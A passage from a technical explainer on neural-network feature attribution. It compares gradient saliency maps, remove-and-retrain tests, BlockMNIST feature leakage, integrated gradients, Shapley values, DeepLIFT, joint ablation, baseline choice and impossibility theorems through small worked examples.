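The probabilities are unchanged, but the gradient of $z_1$ is now $(1, 100)$, and a saliency map would show almost nothing except $x_2$. Removing $x_2$ and measuring the change in the logit would be just as misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that tests that delete pixels measure the change in probability or accuracy.

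*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, whatever the class, while those computed from the probabilities didn't change.

That was deliberate tampering, but ordinary training doesn't rule out such shifts, since the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit gradients of ordinary networks still show recognisable structure because a logit also reflects how typical an image is of its class, which is different from what distinguishes that class from the others.

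To test this, they trained several versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one version to make its logits match the distribution of the images, and another with a penalty on large gradients. They then deleted the pixels that each version's gradients ranked lowest and checked the accuracy of the original network. Both versions' gradients identified unimportant pixels better than the original network's gradients did. It's odd that a different network's gradients would give a better explanation. Perhaps a gradient map can do well on such tests partly by reflecting what the images look like, rather than what the network does with them.

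The shift cancels in differences between logits, and here $z_1 - z_2$ has the correct gradient, $(2, 0)$. With more than two classes, however, someone has to choose which classes to compare. The pixels that distinguish a leopard from a jaguar differ from those that distinguish it from a bus, so each comparison needs its own map.

Using probabilities avoids that choice, but when a network is confident, their gradients are so small that minor irregularities in the function can dominate them. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.001, but it can change the slope by up to 10.

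They advise avoiding logit gradients if possible. The practical evidence is less clear. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods gave considerably different results for logits and probabilities, and that logits were better for locating the relevant region. Large shifts are possible in principle but may not be common in networks that nobody has tampered with.

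### Removing pixels and retraining

These examples don't show how often large gradients fall on unimportant features in real images. Most of the large gradients did in the photograph of the reflex camera, but that was one picture. The usual test is to delete the highest-ranked pixels and measure how much accuracy falls. But a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything the network was trained on, so accuracy may fall no matter which pixels are deleted.

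Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour. This cut a network's accuracy from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network couldn't use it.

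A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replaces the top-ranked share, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the ranking is good, the replacement should remove useful information and make the new network inaccurate. On three large image collections, replacing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients or integrated gradients reduced accuracy less than replacing randomly chosen pixels, at every level of removal from 10 to 90 percent.

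Squaring the scores before ranking the pixels made them slightly better than random. Squaring can't change a ranking by absolute value, so the original version presumably ranked signed values and put pixels with strongly negative scores last. Two methods did far better than random, one by combining squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image and the other by using the variance of the gradients over such copies.

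The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the network being explained. If an image contains two sufficient cues and the original network uses only one, a perfect map would highlight that cue. Once it was removed, the new network would learn the other cue and remain accurate, so the map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels informed the original network, and that a sudden drop as more pixels are removed would reveal redundancy. Their argument gives more reason to trust good scores than bad ones. The 63.53 percent also suggests that pixels in photographs are highly redundant.

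The shape of the deleted area matters as well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses the network:

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

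A random rectangle scores much better on ROAR as an explanation than random dots do. In a 2026 version of the paper, Song and colleagues report that blurring a map improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network. The patchiness of the maps accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in accuracy between methods within each dataset and level of removal. Plain gradient maps are speckled, so their texture probably explains some of their poor performance, but it doesn't explain why they did worse than random dots, which are also speckled.

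### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, turned ROAR into a more direct comparison called DiffROAR. They ranked the pixels of each image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then made two datasets, one with only the top $k$ percent of each image's pixels and one with only the bottom $k$ percent, and trained a new network on each. DiffROAR is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. It should be positive if large gradients mark the more useful pixels, and about zero if the ranking is random.

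For ordinary networks, the results depended on the dataset. They were positive for a simple network that read house numbers and close to zero for one that classified clothing. For the larger ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, they were negative whenever $k$ was below about 40 percent, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

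Adversarially trained networks scored much better. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the error, and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway. These networks had positive scores on all four datasets at every level below 100 percent. With 20 percent of the pixels kept, three other network designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, and around 15 after adversarial training. Larger alterations during training produced higher scores.

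DiffROAR still relies on retrained networks, which Shah and colleagues call its major limitation. The shape of the masks could matter here too, because the maps of adversarially trained networks tend to follow the outlines of objects. Shah and colleagues also checked whether noisy gradients were left over from the random starting weights. The gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, so pixels like the one that never varies don't explain the result.

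### BlockMNIST

To avoid retraining, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

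Networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy on these images. Blanking out the patterned block left almost every prediction unchanged, yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both that block and the digit. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues propose that the gradients mark places where a digit appears in *other* images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this by training new networks on images where the digit was always at the top. The gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit, even without adversarial training.

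A theorem supports the explanation in a simplified setting. Each input consists of $d$ blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a pattern whose sign gives the class, and the other blocks contain only faint noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and is infinitely wide. If training converges, it produces a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. Shah and colleagues prove that the gradient of one such classifier has the same size on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second half.

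The smallest version has ten blocks of one number each and no noise, so an input might have a 1 in second place and zeros everywhere else. The function

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

classifies every such input correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five features, although only $x_2$ contributed to this output. Gradient times input would give all the credit to $x_2$, but only because the other features are zero. The patterned block in BlockMNIST isn't empty.

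Whether this counts as an error depends on the question being asked. The derivative with respect to $x_4$ is correct, because a positive number there would raise the output. Shah and colleagues accept that this is natural in hindsight, but point out that people usually read a saliency map as showing which parts of *this* image led to the prediction.

The patterned block may also matter slightly more than the blanking test suggests, because that test recorded only whether the predicted class changed. Occlusion, which covers small patches and measures the effect on the output, also highlighted both blocks, so the output probably responds to the pattern a little.

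*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) goes further and treats leakage as a fault in the network's decisions. Its method edits a layer using one corrected example, which lowered a leakage score from 3.597 to 2.417 while accuracy fell from 99.17 to 99.03 percent. But the score is calculated from the maps, so if blanking the pattern rarely changed a prediction before the edit, a cleaner map doesn't show that the network now makes its decisions differently.

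### Why adversarial training changes the maps

The ten-number example suggests why adversarial training removes leakage. Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used for this data. Subtracting 0.35 from each of the first five features lowers the sum from 1 to −0.75, so the simple sum gives the wrong class. A safer function ignores any feature between −0.4 and 0.4 and counts only the excess beyond those limits. Under the same attack, it outputs $1 - 0.35 - 0.4 = 0.25$, which still has the right sign. Before the attack, its gradient is 1 for $x_2$ and 0 for every other feature.

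The map is cleaner, but the gradient for $x_4$ no longer shows that a 1 in fourth place would still affect the output. Similarly, the gradient for the hospital tag was zero on X-rays without a tag.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a more general account. If an adversary can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$, the output can move by about

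$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Training against such attacks therefore penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives, which tends to push many of them to zero. For networks with one hidden layer, a close relative of adversarial training provably selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average of this sum plus a measure of complexity. This result holds in the limit of infinite data and width, as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

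Their experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit the theory. Even a small $\epsilon$, which hardly affected accuracy, made the gradients smaller and concentrated them on fewer pixels. The gradients did not become concentrated when the limit was on the attack's overall size instead of the change to each pixel. But the adversarially trained networks that ignored the pattern in BlockMNIST were trained against attacks limited in overall size, so sparsity can't be the whole reason their maps were better.

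Adversarial training also produces a different network, so it can help someone who is about to train a model and wants clearer maps, but it doesn't explain a model already in use. Lunk and colleagues found the usual trade-off, in which larger values of $\epsilon$ reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

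## Measuring larger changes instead of small ones

Adversarial training produces cleaner gradients by changing the network. Another approach is to leave the network unchanged and measure how larger changes to the input affect the output. The best-known methods of this kind compare the output for the actual input with the output for a baseline input, then divide the difference among the input's features.

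### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves every feature from its baseline value to its actual value at the same rate and averages the gradient along the way. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the actual input at $\alpha = 1$. Over a small step between them, the output changes by each feature's slope times that feature's movement, added up over the features. Adding up the steps gives the whole change in output:

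$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property, completeness, puts the scores in the same units as the output. For one molecule that a network classified as active against a target, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 percent of the prediction score and all other pairs −3 percent.

In the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$ along the path, so their sum reaches 1 halfway. The slope with respect to each feature is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.5. Since each feature moves by 1, each scores 0.5, and the scores add up to the full change of 1. The method detects the redundancy because it moves both features together. If only one feature moved while the other stayed at 1, its average slope would be 0, which is also the effect of removing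 that feature alone.

In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

Each point takes one gradient computation. Completeness means the scores should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, one needs more points. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of that change, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

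The function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, shows how the check works. Its slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the exact score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. With ten points, the slope is 1 at only four of them (software usually sets it to 0 at the kink), so the estimate is 0.8. With a hundred points, it is 0.98. Walker and colleagues give a score of 2 for this example, an error the check would also have revealed.

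Whether the extra computation helps depends on the data. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, researchers blanked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels in each of 150 photographs, about a tenth of each image. The class score fell further when they ranked the pixels by integrated gradients than when they used plain gradients. But Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input on handwritten digits, and suggested that saturation is uncommon there. In the retraining tests of Hooker and colleagues, both plain and integrated gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random.

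#### The choice of path

Every smooth path between the same two points gives the same total, but the split between the features can differ. For $f = ab$ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature 0.5. A path that raises $a$ first and then $b$ gives all the credit to $b$, because the output stays at 0 until $b$ starts to change. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022) uses the same function to show how extreme the split can be. If the path runs clockwise once around the edge of the unit square before following the straight line, the scores become 1.5 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$. Each further lap adds 1 to the score for $a$ and subtracts 1 from the score for $b$.

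The main argument for the straight line is fairness, since it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

But integrating along a straight line can still miss a feature that plain ablation would find. One example is $\min(a, b)$ at $a = 1$, $b = 3$, with a baseline of zero. Along the whole path, $a$ is smaller than $b$, so the slope with respect to $b$ is always 0. Integrated gradients scores $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0, even though setting $b$ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

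### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. When applied to features, the method starts from the baseline and adds the features one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

For $\min(1, a+b)$, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5, the same as under integrated gradients. For $\min(a, b)$ at (1, 3), the output rises only when the second feature is added, so each again gets 0.5, but integrated gradients gives all the credit to $a$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, while Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to give all the credit to one input.

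In general, let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ sets. That is about a million runs for 20 features, a billion for 30, and more than $10^{43}$ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Sampling a few orders takes fewer runs, but one order still takes about $d$ runs, or 10,000 for a 100-by-100-pixel image. Most SHAP users rely on KernelSHAP, which estimates the values by fitting a weighted regression to a sample of sets.

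#### What absence means

Computing Shapley values also requires deciding what $v(S)$ is when some features are absent. The usual version of SHAP, called interventional, fills in the absent features with values drawn from the dataset, regardless of which features are present. The conditional version draws those values from cases that match the features present.

Suppose a model computes $f = a$, and column $b$ is an exact copy of $a$. Both columns average 0, and both are 1 for the case in question. The interventional version gives $a$ the full score of 1. The conditional version gives 0.5 to each, because knowing $b$ is enough to predict the output, even though the model never uses $b$. Sarpong and Commey describe an unresolved dispute over which version is better. Some critics object that the conditional version confuses association with causation, while others object that the interventional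 version runs the model on combinations that never occur.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows how much those combinations can matter. In its example, the values of two features always lie on a ring, and the output there clearly depends on both features. The researchers chose the function's values off the ring so that the first feature's interventional SHAP value was zero at every data point. An engineer who averaged these SHAP values over the dataset would wrongly conclude that they could discard the feature.

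Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the values. They prove that a small average over the shuffled data does justify discarding a feature, and the guarantee holds for KernelSHAP even when it approximates the true Shapley values poorly. Few widely used methods have a guarantee of this kind.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on just the baseline and the input, without the path or the sets, and records how much each neuron's value differs between the two runs. It then works backwards as backpropagation does, but replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input.

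The function $\min(1, a+b)$ equals $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. As $(a, b)$ goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is 0.5, while the slope at (1, 1) is 0. Using the ratio in place of the slope gives each feature a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the change in the function's output, and computing them takes only one backward pass.

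This basic rule fails on $\min(a, b)$ in the same way as integrated gradients. A second rule handles positive and negative contributions separately and averages over the order in which they are added, so $a$ and $b$ each get half the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues tested both rules on simulated DNA in which one output required two short patterns. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the basic rule sometimes missed one of the patterns, and using the second rule in the later part of the network fixed this.

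The drawback is that DeepLIFT scores depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. These two functions agree at every input:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(a) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(b)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(a - 1) - \text{ReLU}(b)\big).$$

At $a = 3$, $b = 1$ with a baseline of zero, the basic rule gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients gives them 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

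### Joint ablation

All three methods give each feature a single number, and quite different models can produce the same numbers. In the three models below, the input is (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), and integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT all give each feature 0.5:

| Model | Drop if one feature is removed | Drop if both are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | 1 |
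| Each adds half: $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are necessary: $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | 1 | 1 |

An engineer who wants to know whether one feature can be removed needs the values in the middle column, which can't be recovered from the scores. Sharing credit also gives each feature in a large group of substitutes a low score. If any one of ten features is enough to raise the output by 1, each scores 0.1, less than an unrelated feature that adds 0.2 by itself.

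Joint ablation measures the last two columns directly by removing sets of features and comparing the joint effect with the effect of removing each feature alone. Choosing the sets is difficult. Testing every pair is feasible for a few hundred components but not for all the pixels of a photograph, and it would still miss cases where any one of three features can replace the other two.

Removing random sets of features is of limited help. A random half of the features contains both members of a given pair about a quarter of the time, so sixteen tries have a 99 percent chance of removing both at least once. But removing half the features will usually ruin a prediction anyway. Removing a random tenth does less damage, but that tenth contains both members only about 1 percent of the time, so a 99 percent chance takes roughly 460 tries. Choosing features based on what is known about the network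 works better. For example, Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers in GPT-2 small, so Gong and colleagues could remove those heads first and then test the rest.

### Choosing a baseline

A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero under integrated gradients, as it does under gradient times input, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. It also scores zero under DeepLIFT, ablation, and Shapley values computed from a single baseline. The zero is correct in the sense that a feature that didn't change can't account for a difference in the output, but it doesn't show what would happen if the feature took some other value.

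The baseline must also lie outside any flat region that contains the input. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, but a baseline of 1.5 gives 0.

In the hospital records described earlier, where the risk score depends only on age, the baseline alone can decide which column gets the credit. For example, a patient born in 1948 visits in 2015, aged 67, and has a risk score of 1. If the baseline is a seven-year-old who visited in the same year and has a risk score of 0, the birth year gets an attribution of 1 and the visit year gets 0. If the baseline is instead a seven-year-old born in 1948 who visited in 1955, the visit year gets all the credit, and this attribution is also accurate.

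*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with no signal and an output near zero, such as a black image. A low output alone isn't enough, because someone can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's output for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attribution scores would partly describe the microscope. For text, the paper uses vectors of zeros, which correspond to no actual word. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing whatever one wants to measure differences against. For DNA, they used the average frequency of each letter, or shuffled copies of the input sequence.

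Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the dataset makes the choice of baseline less arbitrary, but a feature the model uses can still score zero. In a linear model, this happens when the feature is at its average value.

### Crossing a gap in the data

In the two-cluster example, where every gradient is zero, integrated gradients gives the right answer if the baseline is in one cluster and the input is in the other. With a single feature, completeness means the score must equal the change in output from baseline to input, whatever the network does in between. If both are in the same cluster, the score is zero.

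With several features, the way integrated gradients divides a change in output among them depends on the model's behavior between possible inputs. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are yes-or-no columns coded as 1 and 0. The models $ab$ and $a^2b$ then give the same output in every possible case. For the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients assigns $a$ and $b$ 1/2 each in the first model but 2/3 and 1/3 in the second, because it uses slopes at values such as $a = 0.4$, which no case can have. Shapley values are 1/2 each in both models because they use only the four possible cases.

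Shapley values have a similar weakness when columns depend on each other. If the baseline for the 67-year-old patient is a child born in 1978 who visited in 1985, mixing the two records gives either a visit in 2015 by someone born in 1978 or a visit in 1985 by someone born in 1948. Both people are 37, an age that appears nowhere in the data, so the Shapley values rely on outputs that nobody has tested. Ablation produces the same mixtures. DeepLIFT doesn't, because it runs the network only on the two real records, but how it divides the change in output among the columns depends on how the network is built.

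*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a generative network to learn the shape of the data, then replaces the straight-line path with the shortest path within that shape, to keep the inputs along it realistic. This could make intermediate images more natural, but the path must still cross any true gap in the data, just as any continuous path from age 7 to age 67 passes through 37.

Integrated gradients do not work at all on decision trees, because the average slope is zero even when the output changes by 1. Completeness fails here because it requires a function without jumps. Shapley values and ablation still work because they compare outputs directly.

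### Cancellation along the path

Positive and negative slopes can cancel between the baseline and the input. Let $f = 1 - |x - 1|$, which might describe a blood reading that is worrying only in its middle range. From a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so the score is zero. Ablation and Shapley values also give zero, because the output is the same at both ends. The plain gradient at $x = 2$ is −1, so it shows a dependence on $x$ that the other methods miss.

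Slopes for different features can also cancel each other out, as Miglani and colleagues found where the output was flat. Individual pixels still collect positive or negative scores there, which appear as speckle on the map. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a method that bends the path to limit the influence of large gradients. The method's scores still add up to the change in output, but Sarpong and Commey point out that it no longer guarantees equal scores for interchangeable features.

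Walker and colleagues keep the straight path and multiply each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point, so stretches where the output is flat add nothing to the score. On ImageNet photographs, this did better than integrated gradients and three variants in tests that insert or delete pixels. They also claim the method keeps the formal properties of integrated gradients, but their formula doesn't satisfy completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the change in output. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from 0 to 2, the score is 2 but the output changes by 1.

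Suppressor variables also remain a problem. For $f = a - b$ at $a = 3$, $b = 2$, with a baseline of zero, the scores are 3 for $a$ and −2 for $b$, so $b$ still gets a large score even though it only cancels noise.

### Features that the output doesn't use

If a hidden unit has an output weight of zero, every method in this section gives it a score of zero, however large the change. This is deliberate, because the standard requirements for such methods include a zero score for any feature the output doesn't depend on. Finding out what the unit has learned requires a probe or a new output layer.

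A larger change can help, however, when the explained input lacks a cue that the network uses. The X-ray network described earlier adds 5 to its output when it detects a hospital tag. For an untagged image, a black baseline gives the tag a score of zero. A tagged baseline gives it −5, because the output is 5 lower than it would be with the tag. If a tenth of the baselines have tags, the average score is −0.5. Drawing baselines from the training data can therefore expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, if someone looks at the scores for that part of the image.

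### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that for some common questions about a model's behaviour, answers inferred from scores like these can be no better than guesses.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that adding models together adds their scores. The theorem also requires a moderately flexible class of models, and neural networks easily qualify.

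A small example shows why it holds. Take these two models, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

$$f_1 = x, \qquad f_2 = 3x - 2x^2.$$

Both models' outputs rise from 0 to 1, so completeness gives $x$ a score of 1 in each. But the slope at $x = 1$ is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second, so raising $x$ slightly would raise the first output and lower the second. Anyone who sees only the score has to treat the two models alike. If they predict a rise 80 percent of the time, they will be right about the first model 80 percent of the time and about the second 20 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing at the same rate without the score.

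One can give the score any value by changing the model near the baseline, without changing its behaviour near the input. This argument extends by linearity to models with many features, such as a model that adds up a separate function of each feature.

The plain gradient isn't complete, but Bilodeau and colleagues confirm that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model, and the gradient fails on the larger changes that integrated gradients was designed to capture.

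A method can be both complete and linear, and the theorem concerns what one can conclude from its scores. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore not quite right.

#### Does it matter for real networks?

The theorem describes the worst case, and training may rarely produce a model that behaves quite differently near an input than near the baseline. Saturated networks do something similar, though, because their output climbs steeply near the baseline and is nearly flat near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that researchers have already seen attribution methods fail in many cases, although those failures may have had other causes.

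Their advice is to decide what one wants to know and then test it on the model. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a modest increase in one feature can ever lower the output. If a tenth of such increases do, trying 44 at random gives a 99 percent chance of finding one. This takes no more runs than integrated gradients and answers the question directly. But for groups of features, the number of runs grows exponentially. Testing every combination for 20 features takes over a million runs even with only two values per feature, so direct testing has the same difficulty as joint ablation.

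Complete attributions still accurately account for the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. A lender who explains a score by comparing the applicant with a typical one may need nothing more. But the theorem applies when the applicant wants to know what to change.

#### Later results

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a broader negative conclusion that includes gradients. They start with all the functions a model might be, given its output for one input, and ask whether an explanation narrows these to a simpler set. A set is simpler if its functions are less able to fit random labels. A differentiable function whose gradient is known at one point can still do almost anything a short distance away, so knowing the gradient leaves the set as complex as before. SHAP also fails to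 give a simpler set when the functions are decision trees of unlimited depth.

Gradients and SHAP both become informative when the model is known to be simple enough. For gradients, this means limits on the slope and curvature, similar to the bound $M$ in the discussion of first-order estimates, and for SHAP it means shallow trees. An explanation can also become informative if its provider guarantees that it holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

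Their standard is demanding, because an explanation of one decision need not reveal anything about how the model handles other cases. But the standard does rule out a common use of these methods, in which an auditor draws conclusions about the whole model from a few explanations.

Switching to another method with the same formal properties is unlikely to help. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual requirements, including completeness and linearity, tend to make methods produce similar scores.

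Redundant features impose a further limit. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is close to a linear function of others. For a collinear pair, they write, the order amounts to a coin flip. If the data contain two copies of a column, for example, one training run may rely on the first copy and another run on the second. They recommend averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models, which shows what such models generally rely on but not what any particular one relies on.

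### The methods compared

The table assumes that the baseline differs from the input and lies outside any flat region or cluster that contains the input. "Unused features" are features that never affect the output.

| Method | Saturation | Redundancy | Separated values | Unused features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | Misses it | Misses it | Misses them if the output is flat within each cluster | Zero |
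| Removing one feature | Finds it | Misses it if a substitute is enough | Finds them, but may create impossible combinations | Zero |
| Integrated gradients | Finds it | Shares the credit among substitutes | Gives the right total, but the split depends on untested inputs; fails if the output jumps | Zero |
| Shapley values | Finds it | Shares the credit among substitutes | Finds them, but may use impossible combinations | Zero |
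| DeepLIFT | Finds it | Shares the credit among substitutes | Gives the right total, but the split depends on how the network is built | Zero |
| Joint ablation | Finds it | Finds it if one tries the right set | Finds them, but may create impossible combinations | Zero |
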